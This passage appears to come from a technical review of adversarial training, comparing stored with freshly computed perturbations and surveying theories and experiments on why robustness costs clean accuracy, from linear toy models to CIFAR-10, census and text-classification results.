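One problem is that the perturbations allowed for a single example fill a 26-dimensional box with about 67 million corners, while the stored data contain only one corner per example, the same one for every example with that label. Training makes the model accurate at that corner but does nothing to improve accuracy in the rest of the box, including the centre, where the unaltered example lies. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about deep networks, that stored perturbations only push a model to fit those exact points, whereas fresh ones make it accurate in a region around each image.

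Fresh perturbations also have a coverage problem, though a milder one. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows that in high dimensions, even all the allowed perturbations of every image in a realistic training set together cover almost none of the space near the data.

A model can also learn to predict the label from the stored shift, because positive examples all moved down and negative examples all moved up. Taken together, the weak features predict the label 84.1% of the time in the original data. In the stored data they predict it 93.3% of the time, but with the signs reversed. The attack was meant to make the training data harder to classify, but it has made classification easier and taught the model a rule that is backwards on clean data.

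The same thing happens with real images. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a linear model to predict each CIFAR-10 image's label from its stored perturbation alone. It reached 91.5% training accuracy, compared with 49.9% for a linear model trained on the clean images. When Fowl and colleagues trained a standard deep network, ResNet-18, only on stored PGD images, it scored 6.25% on clean test images, below the 10% expected from guessing. The same network scored 94.56% when trained on clean images and 90.52% when trained on images with random noise, so the damage came from the direction of the perturbations rather than their size.

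Fowl and colleagues explain the damage slightly differently. They think the attack inserts features of a wrong class, so training on the result resembles training on mislabelled data. When they relabelled each image with the wrong class that the original network predicted for it, the data became useful for training again. Both explanations fit the linear example, where the attack gives a positive example's weak features the sign they have on average in negative examples. If the developer swapped every label in the stored data, the retrained model's clean accuracy would rise from 26.4% to 73.6%.

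The worst direction for a perturbation changes when the weights change. The stored perturbation lowered the undefended model's average y(w·x) by 3. Retraining reversed the sign of all 25 weak weights, so the same perturbation raises the new model's average by 3.5, while a recomputed one lowers it by 4.

A smaller budget shows that this last problem is the decisive one here. With ε = 0.1, the attack reduces the weak features' means from 0.2 to 0.1 but cannot make them negative. Retraining on the stored data gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, all still positive, so the stored perturbation is still the worst one. The retrained model is therefore the robust optimum for that budget, with 84.8% robust accuracy against 83.9% for the undefended model. The stored data still cover only one corner of the box, and the shift still depends on the label, but neither reduces robust accuracy. In this model, stored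 perturbations work for budgets below 0.2 and fail for budgets above it.

### Adding the clean data back

Keeping the original examples in the training set only partly solves the problem. With equal numbers of clean and stored examples, a least-squares fit gives weak weights of −0.05 for a strong weight of 1. Clean accuracy recovers to 76.7%. Accuracy under a fresh attack recovers to 35.8%, which is higher than the undefended model's 24.0% but about half the attainable figure. The result can be worse on real data. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026), a logistic regression on census records had 29.58% balanced accuracy under attack when trained on clean data plus stored perturbations, against 71.88% with fresh ones.

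### Retraining fully against each new attack

If the worst direction has changed, the developer can attack the new model and train again, but in this example the process never converges. The retrained model has negative weights on the weak features, so the next attack shifts those features the other way and gives them a mean of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 times the label. The next model has weights of +0.7 on them. The attack on that model brings the mean back to −0.3, and the cycle repeats.

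| Round | Each weak weight | Accuracy on its own training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data) | 0.2 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 24.0% |
| 1 | −0.3 | 94.3% | 26.4% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 99.98% | 87.1% | 7.9% |
| 3 | −0.3 | 94.3% | 26.4% | 0.08% |

The developer computes fresh perturbations for each round, but after every later round the model is less robust than the undefended model. The developer trains for so long on each set that, by the end of the round, the perturbations are out of date in the same way as stored ones.

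Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that this cycling also occurs without normally distributed noise. They study a linear classifier trained with the loss of a support vector machine, and assume only that each feature's mean has the same size but opposite sign in the two classes and that the features are independent given the label. They call a feature non-robust if its mean is no larger than the budget. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or negative, and a negative weight is followed by one that is zero or positive. They also prove that on data like those above, with one strong feature and many weak ones, the weights never converge if certain conditions hold. The budget must be more than twice the weak means (here the budget is 0.5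 and twice the weak mean is 0.4), the features' variances must be bounded, and both the number of weak features and the penalty on large weights must be big enough.

The test used synthetic data with one strong feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones. Alternating between attack and retraining produced a model with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A model trained directly on the exact worst-case loss scored about 70% on both.

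In experiments by Balcan and colleagues, adversarial training failed because the weights were updated too many times per attack, although the paper's title attributes the failure to adversarial training itself. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with a perturbation budget of 64/255. With five weight updates per attack, the alternating method reached about 20% robust accuracy after ten rounds, compared with about 80% for training on the exact worst-case loss. With one update per attack, the two methods did about equally well. The alternating method's robust accuracy was about ten points lower with two updates per attack than with one, and almost twenty points lower with three. Balcan and colleagues call the result for single updates surprising, but it follows from Danskin's theorem, because for a single update the two methods compute the same gradient.

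### A stored perturbation that would work

Balcan and colleagues show that, despite this cycle, the game between attacker and developer has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. The developer's equilibrium choice is unique and gives every non-robust feature zero weight. The attacker's can be the shift used above to prove the 69.1% limit, which exactly cancels the weak features' means and uses the full budget only on the strong feature.

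A developer who stored that perturbation and trained on it would get the robust optimum, so training on stored data can work. But finding the right perturbation requires solving the min-max problem first. An attack on the undefended model overshoots because it shifts every feature by the full 0.5.

Suppose the developer keeps the old attacks, adding the new perturbed examples to a pool after each round and refitting to the whole pool by least squares. Unlike in the single-attack approach, each set comes from an attack on the latest model at the time. Some sets in the pool have a weak-feature mean of −0.3 and others +0.7, and each new attack pulls the average back towards zero. Robust accuracy is 53.3% with two sets and 66.4% with three.

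How well this works in general depends on how the classifier is refitted. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, consider a developer who keeps all the clean data and every past attack, and in each round finds some linear classifier that gets all of them right. They limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of each feature's change. Even with two training points, the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given safety margin can grow exponentially with the number of features. This is a worst case, in which the fitting procedure always picks a bad classifier among those that fit, but it shows that a classifier can get every past attack right and still fail on the next one.

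### Small steps on fresh perturbations

The usual training loop avoids the problem by making one small weight update per attack. For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues substituted the exact worst perturbation into the cross-entropy loss. Leaving out the constant term, the result is the average over the data of

ln( 1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x) ) )

(Their printed formula also multiplies the ε term by y, which would turn the attack into a help for one of the classes. The version here agrees with the one in Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi.)

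This loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. It has kinks wherever a weight is zero, and an update at a kink follows a subgradient, which is any slope between the slopes on either side. Charles and colleagues point out that a gradient step on fresh perturbations is exactly a subgradient step on the worst-case loss. They prove that, for separable data, such steps reach a margin as large as the budget in a number of updates that grows only polynomially as the problem gets harder, while gradient descent on clean data alone can need exponentially many.

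In the example, the slope of this loss with respect to a weak weight v is

- 0.3S + Qv when v is positive
- −0.7S + Qv when v is negative

S and Q are averages over the data and lie between 0 and 1. S is large when the attack often succeeds. The slope is positive for positive weights and negative for negative ones, so every update moves the weak weights towards zero. An update can overshoot zero, but with a learning rate η below 1 it cannot go past −0.3η or 0.7η. Full retraining made the weak weights swing between −0.3 and 0.7, and small steps shrink that swing by a factor of at least 1/η.

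Training starts from the undefended model with a learning rate of 0.01. The weak weights reach zero after a little over a hundred updates and then stay between −0.003 and 0.007, while the strong weight settles near 1. Robust accuracy is still 67.3% at either end of the weak weights' range, and a smaller learning rate brings it closer to 69.1%.

The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that their term is instead inside the logarithm, so its effect fades on examples the model already classifies confidently, whereas weight decay penalizes the weights however confident the model is. They also found that weight decay is a poor substitute in deeper networks. Their MNIST network trained well on perturbations of size 0.25, but an L1 penalty on its first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left it stuck at over 5% training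 error.

### Where deep networks differ

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation is the same for every example with a given label. In a deep network, the input gradient varies from image to image, so the shift is a less uniform cue. The results of Yu and Fowl suggest that the shift is still a strong cue.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere in the box of allowed perturbations. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested how far this holds for image networks built from linear pieces. The straight line from a test image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, and the gradient along it differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. They conclude that real networks do not satisfy the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. In networks trained for robustness, the line crossed up to five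 times fewer pieces over the same distance, so the linear assumption may fit these networks better than undefended ones.

The convexity argument doesn't carry over to deep networks either, because their worst-case loss may have more than one local minimum. Even on Gaussian data, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) restricts its analysis to linear classifiers because analysing adversarial training of non-linear ones is "highly nontrivial".

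The example's accuracy figures are a poor guide to accuracy on photographs. Accuracy in the example cannot exceed 69.1% because the classes overlap heavily once the attacker has moved them, whereas people can still recognise a photograph after a change of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training point while giving different points different outputs, but that a large enough deep network can represent such a function. This does not guarantee that training will find it.

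The calculations also assume unlimited data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find more complicated behaviour when the training set is limited, even for linear classifiers. In one of their Gaussian examples, clean accuracy falls, rises and then falls again as the training budget grows, and the shape of the curve depends on the number of training examples per feature.

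## Theories of why robustness costs clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. Accuracy fell by about eight percentage points both in the linear example and for the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. A better attack during training may not prevent this drop, because it occurred in the linear example even with an exact solution to the min-max problem.

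Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Some think the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy is inherent in the data. Others blame training sets that are too small, or training methods that fail to find a classifier that would do well on both.

### A conflict in the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task, similar to the linear example, in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The strong feature now equals the label y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small. A classifier that uses the average of the weak features is right more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak features.

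An attacker with a budget of 2η can shift each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which makes them look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The averaging classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift, 0.06, is too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

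p δ / (1 − p)

Let u be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is then pu + (1 − p)v.

If an attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like a clean example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore classifies the attacked example correctly only when it would misclassify that clean one, which happens at rate v. By the same reasoning, it correctly classifies attacked examples with a wrong strong feature at rate u. Its accuracy under this attack is pv + (1 − p)u.

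With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a v of at most 20%, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack.

More data cannot help here, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. But the limit holds only if p is below 1. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and score 100% on both clean and perturbed inputs. For photographs, p = 1 would mean that the patterns a small perturbation cannot reverse are always enough to identify the object. Human vision suggests that they nearly always are. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use easily reversed patterns that people ignore.

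### Non-robust features in photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether real images contain anything like the weak features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

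Their main experiment trained networks on images that look mislabelled.

1. Take a training image and choose a target class.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinarily trained network assigns it to the target class.
3. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

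A person looking at the new training set would see a picture of a dog labelled "cat", so the visible content gives no useful guidance. One version used random target labels. In the other, the original class determined the target, so every dog image might be labelled "cat". Restricted ImageNet, in the right-hand column, groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

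| Training data | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target set by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most persuasive. In that version, the visible content predicts the training label but predicts the wrong class on the test set, so a network that relied on it would score worse than guessing. The networks must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs. With random targets, a small part of the accuracy may come from robust features that the perturbation shifted slightly towards the target class.

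The same idea may explain why attacks transfer. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues found that transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the perturbed images.

Their definition of a feature is too broad to show what these patterns look like. Prach and Lampert (2024) give a more concrete example in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They used principal component analysis, which splits images into directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 such directions. Removing the first 512 leaves only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the rest still reached about 85% accuracy. The last 1,024 directions hold 0.02% of the variation, and a network trained on those alone scored about 39%,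 compared with 10% for guessing. A small perturbation can erase patterns this faint, so a robust classifier cannot use them.

Some adversarial examples instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, without adding or removing any useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs. Fixing them should not reduce clean accuracy, because the model loses nothing that helped it classify ordinary images.

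The existence of non-robust features also doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and robust. Their experiment shows that ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from patterns that adversarial training teaches them to ignore, but it doesn't show whether other patterns could make up the loss.

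### Too little training data

Unlike the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the one in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) has a good robust classifier, but finding it takes much more data. The two classes are normally distributed around θ and −θ, where θ is a list of d values of typical size 1. The noise in each feature can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

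One training example is enough for high clean accuracy if the developer multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are very noisy, but on clean data the errors mostly cancel over many features. Under attack they don't cancel, because the attacker gains from the size of every weight, including the part that is only noise.

The formula from the linear example shows how large the difference can be. With 10,000 features whose means are +1 or −1, noise with a standard deviation of 6, and a budget of 0.25, weights from a single example typically give about 99.7% clean accuracy and 28% robust accuracy. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to raise robust accuracy above 99.9%.

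In general, Schmidt and colleagues prove that about ε²√d examples are enough to train a robust classifier, and that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. In the proof of the lower bound, the attacker has the same training data as the developer. The attacker uses the data to form the best estimate of θ, then subtracts that estimate from each positive example. With few examples, every entry of the estimate is smaller than the budget, so this perturbation is allowed, and it removes everything that the training data revealed about the difference between the classes.

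How much extra data robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data. In another of their models, every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST pixels are also close to two-valued, and adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network reduced the data it needed. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference.

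The experiments on photographs fit this account. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving after far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

Prach and Lampert prove that the shortage of training data can be far worse. In their construction, all features but one are +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them, like a lookup table. The remaining feature is tiny, and its sign always gives the label. A linear classifier that reads the tiny feature has perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the lookup table. For a million training examples, the construction uses 26 ordinary features, which have 67 million combinations.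 The training data cover at most 1.5% of those, and the classifier can only guess the rest. On average over all such tables, no algorithm reaches 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists for each table.

Real datasets show a much milder version of this pattern. Prach and Lampert studied networks whose robustness can be proved and found that doubling the training data reliably raised proven robust accuracy by about five points, while extra computation on the same data helped much less. The figure may not carry over to PGD training, because these networks were not adversarially trained and the budget limited the overall length of the perturbation.

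### How correct training data can raise clean error

These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that the images adversarial training adds can lower clean accuracy when the training set is small, even though their labels are correct.

In a version of their example with three features, the target is the first feature plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The training set has one point, (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many sets of weights fit this point, and the training method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1), which gets the first weight wrong and the other two right.

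Adding the point (1, 1, 0), also with its correct target of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit both points to (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. When the features are uncorrelated, the new error outweighs the improvement if the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's, and the average squared error on clean data goes up.

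The true rule fits the extra point perfectly, but two points still don't determine all three weights, and choosing the smallest weights that fit gives a poor solution. With enough points to determine all three, the problem disappears. Raghunathan and colleagues observed something similar on CIFAR-10, where the difference in clean error between adversarially and ordinarily trained networks shrank as they added labelled images.

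Robust self-training, a proposed remedy, uses unlabelled images. The developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label the extra images, and then runs adversarial training on both the original and the newly labelled images. This keeps the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, there is a proof that the method's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's and that attacks do not increase its error.

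Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, ten times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, raised PGD training's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Since both rose, the 2017 network had probably not reached a limit set by the data. An ordinary network trained without the extra images still scored higher on clean images, at 95.2%.

### The case that the cost is avoidable

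Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on standard image datasets. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class, where distance means the largest difference in any single pixel value. If this distance is more than twice the perturbation budget, perturbations within the budget cannot turn images from different classes into the same image.

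| Dataset | Usual budget in their tests | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. Distances between test images and training images of other classes were similar.

If every two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is right on every clean image and on every image an attacker has moved by less than r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A perturbed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier gets it right. Yang and colleagues point out that the task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its strong feature is sometimes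 wrong and its normally distributed features can take any value, so the classes overlap.

The separation condition is weak, however. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, it requires only that images of different classes differ by more than 16 brightness levels in at least one of 3,072 values, and almost any two photographs do. Separation also shows only that a good classifier exists, not that it can be learned. Constructing the classifier in the proof requires knowing every image that could ever belong to each class, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a finite dataset do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. In Prach and Lampert's lookup-table task, the classes are separated by far more than the budget, yet no algorithm can learn to classify robustly from the data available.

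Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for failing to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 99.8% on clean training images but 83.5% on clean test images. Under attack, it scored about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout to adversarial training on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by under two points and left accuracy under attack about the same. A large gap between training and test accuracy is also expected with too little data, so these results don't show whether the training methods or a shortage of data is responsible.

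Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, give more specific evidence that the training procedure contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. They singled out the CIFAR-10 images that a model classifies correctly but can misclassify after a perturbation of a tenth of the usual budget. Training with much weaker perturbations on just these images improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images instead sharply reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training applies the full budget to every image, so it may lose some clean accuracy without gaining robustness in return.

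### TRADES and the dial between the two accuracies

The cause is disputed, but developers still have to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a training method that lets developers set this trade-off directly.

It starts from a way of splitting up the errors. When a model fails on an image under attack, either it already gets the unaltered image wrong, or it gets that image right and some allowed perturbation changes the prediction. No image can be in both groups, so

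robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the prediction changes. For the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, a 20-step attack gave a robust error of 54.2%, made up of 12.7 points of natural error and 41.5 points of boundary error.

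Neither error has a useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace both with smooth upper bounds. With two classes, the model outputs a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction, so a perturbed image x′ gets a different prediction from x when f(x)f(x′) is negative. The bound on the boundary error uses a positive number λ and a decreasing loss φ that is never negative and is at least 1 at zero. Whenever the predictions differ, φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1. Its largest value over the allowed perturbations, averaged over the images, is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. An ordinary classification loss similarly gives an upper bound on the natural error.

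For several classes, the method minimises

E [ L(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max_{δ ∈ S} D( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ]

where f(x) is now the network's full output, and D measures how much two outputs differ, using cross-entropy in their experiments. The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. The attack is still PGD against the current weights, but it starts from a tiny random shift, because at the unaltered image the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

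When the weight 1/λ is near zero, training is almost ordinary. When it is very large, training pushes the model towards giving every input the same output, which no attack can change but which is useless for classification. These results are for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
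| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the robustness setting increases, each additional point of accuracy under attack requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about four points and raises accuracy under attack by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about five points and raises accuracy under attack by six. On MNIST, the setting barely affected clean accuracy, which stayed above 99% throughout.

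The split into natural and boundary error holds for any model, so it can't show that lowering one must raise the other. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with points on a line whose labels alternate in intervals of width ε. The most accurate classifier labels every interval correctly but fails on every point under attack, while one that always predicts the same label is right half the time with or without an attack. But in this example an attacker can change a point's true label, which perturbation budgets for photographs are meant to prevent.

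Other changes to training can also improve both clean and robust accuracy without changing the weight that balances them. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to the training of one TRADES model on SVHN, its clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, is among those who argue that the trade-off is avoidable.

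### What more data and larger models should do

The explanations make different predictions about the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially and ordinarily trained models.

| Cause of the gap | With more training data | With larger models |
|---|---|---|
| The data force a choice | It remains, however much data there is | It remains, once models are large enough to reach the limit |
| Too little data | It shrinks towards zero | It changes little unless the data also grow |
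| Poor training methods | It shrinks if the data make up for the method's faults | It shrinks only if the method can use the extra capacity |

Larger models have helped so far. Widening the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues raised their clean accuracy by eight points. All three explanations allow for this, because a small network may fall well short of whatever limit the data impose. Prach and Lampert doubt that size is still the main obstacle, because their robust networks could already fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly and failed only on new images.

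Adding training data should be the better test, but the published results differ. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and that the cost appeared as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the cost shrank as the training set grew.

Both patterns can occur in the same simple model. Raghunathan et al. describe concurrent work by Min et al. in which the gap first widens with more data, then closes if the attacker is weak. The gap never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true label. A toy model can prove that each outcome is possible, but not which one applies to photographs. That depends on how often robust patterns alone identify the object and how many images a network needs to learn them. Nobody has measured either quantity for CIFAR-10,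 and its 50,000 training images may be too few to show whether the gap eventually closes.

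## Experiments that compare fixed with fresh perturbations

The linear example showed that stored perturbations can go out of date as the weights change, but not how much robustness is lost on real data. To measure this directly, researchers train the same kind of model on fixed perturbations and on fresh ones, then attack the final weights of each. In these experiments, the advantage of fresh perturbations ranges from nothing to about seventy percentage points.

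### Census records

Rivas and Frank report the largest gap. Their models use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker may change six numeric features, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to ε standard deviations each, but may not change categories such as occupation.

Rivas and Frank tested a logistic regression and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. To train on fixed perturbations, they used PGD to attack a frozen, undefended model and added ten perturbed copies of the data to the clean records. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high earners and low earners, so guessing scores 50%. They attacked each finished model with ten-step PGD.

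| Model | Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No defence | 76.45% | 73.08% | 68.82% | 64.12% |
| Logistic regression | Fixed | 69.56% | 54.98% | 40.38% | 29.58% |
| Logistic regression | Fresh | 74.02% | 73.28% | 72.54% | 71.88% |
| Small network | No defence | 78.27% | 73.77% | 68.58% | 62.75% |
| Small network | Fixed | 78.61% | 34.12% | 13.17% | 4.45% |
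| Small network | Fresh | 77.53% | 76.61% | 75.55% | 74.20% |

Training on fixed perturbations made both models much easier to attack than training with no defence. The small network trained this way had the highest clean accuracy in the table, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. But an attack with ε = 0.1 lowered its accuracy by more than 44 points, compared with 4.5 points for the undefended network. At ε = 0.3, the attack reversed 93.6% of its correct predictions, against 18.6% for the undefended network and 3.3% for the one trained on fresh perturbations.

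The choice of cut-off between high and low earners doesn't explain the collapse. Rivas and Frank also measured how often a model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. Under the strongest attack, the undefended network ranked such pairs correctly 73% of the time, and the network trained on fixed perturbations did so 2.4% of the time.

### Why the stored copies may have done harm

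The stored shift probably acted as a misleading cue, as in the linear example, where it helped to reveal the correct label. Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation. A new network can lower its training loss by becoming very sensitive to that shift, and an attacker can exploit the same sensitivity by shifting the features the opposite way. This would explain the steep fall at ε = 0.1.

The ratio of stored to clean examples probably matters too. When we refit the linear example with ten stored examples for every clean one, as in the census experiment, instead of one, robust accuracy drops from 35.8% to 0.5%. A developer who adds more copies of an old attack to get more protection may therefore get less. A simple test would be to train census models with one, two and five stored copies per clean example.

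The census comparison reports the results for fixed perturbations only as means over the runs, without the spread between random seeds. Chance is still unlikely to explain a seventy-point gap, because the standard deviation at ε = 0.3 was below half a point for the other models in the table. The comparison also uses only one dataset, and the attacker can produce records that no real person could have, for instance by changing the number of years of education but not the qualification.

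The training attacks were also too short to use the full nominal budget of 0.3. Each took ten steps of 0.01 from the clean record, so no feature could move by more than 0.10. The models trained on fresh perturbations still resisted shifts three times as large, and longer training attacks might have made them more robust.

### Synonym swaps in text

Fixed perturbations did better on text. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) attacked text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. The attacker could replace about one word in ten, and automatic checks rejected synonyms that changed the part of speech or the meaning, or that read unnaturally.

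Words can't change by a small amount along a gradient, so the attacker has to search. The main attack swaps one word at a time and continues from whichever version gives the correct label the lowest probability. If a series of swaps fails, the attack goes back to an earlier version. During training, the attack could run the model up to 1,000 times per text.

For the fixed version, Ivgi and Berant attacked a finished model once for each training text, then trained a new model on the original and altered texts together. For the fresh version, half of every batch consisted of texts attacked against the current weights. They also tried stored random swaps, chosen without running any model. A text counted towards robust accuracy only if the model classified it correctly and neither of two different search attacks changed the prediction.

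They used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (full reviews), and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| | SST-2 | BoolQ | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9 | 98 | 242 |
| Estimated variants per text | 28 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10⁶⁴ |
| Robust accuracy, no defence | 80.5% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| Robust accuracy, one stored attack per text | 84.6% | 62.3% | 54.3% |
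| Robust accuracy, eight stored random variants per text | 83.3% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Robust accuracy, fresh attacks | 85.3% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| Training time with stored attacks (ordinary training = 1) | 5 | 63 | 60 |
| Training time with fresh attacks (ordinary training = 1) | 21 | 216 | 271 |

Stored attacks improved robustness on all three datasets, but on IMDB they improved it only about a third as much as fresh attacks did. Training with fresh attacks raised clean accuracy from 93.4% to 94.2% on IMDB and from 84.5% to 86.5% on BoolQ, and lowered it slightly on SST-2, from 91.9% to 91.7%.

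A faster attack recovers much of the benefit without training for 271 times as long as usual. Ivgi and Berant ran TextFooler, an older and weaker attack that never goes back to an earlier version of the text, against the current weights, and robust accuracy on IMDB rose to 67.4%. Training took 58 times as long as usual. Training on stored attacks, which the stronger search had generated against an old model, took about as long but reached only 54.3%.

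Training on fresh attacks also gave better protection against an attack that none of the models had seen in training, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the most successful texts. On IMDB, this attack failed on 54.1% of texts with no defence, 64.1% after training on stored attacks and 81.9% after training on fresh ones.

Random variants did surprisingly well, given that random noise had been nearly useless on images in 2014. On IMDB, training with one random variant per text gave 50.3% robust accuracy, less than with one stored attack. Using eight gave 60.9%, more than with a stored attack, and training took only eight times as long as usual. Random variants don't go out of date, because they don't target a particular set of weights. They also give the model several versions of each text to train on, instead of the single version a stored attack provides.

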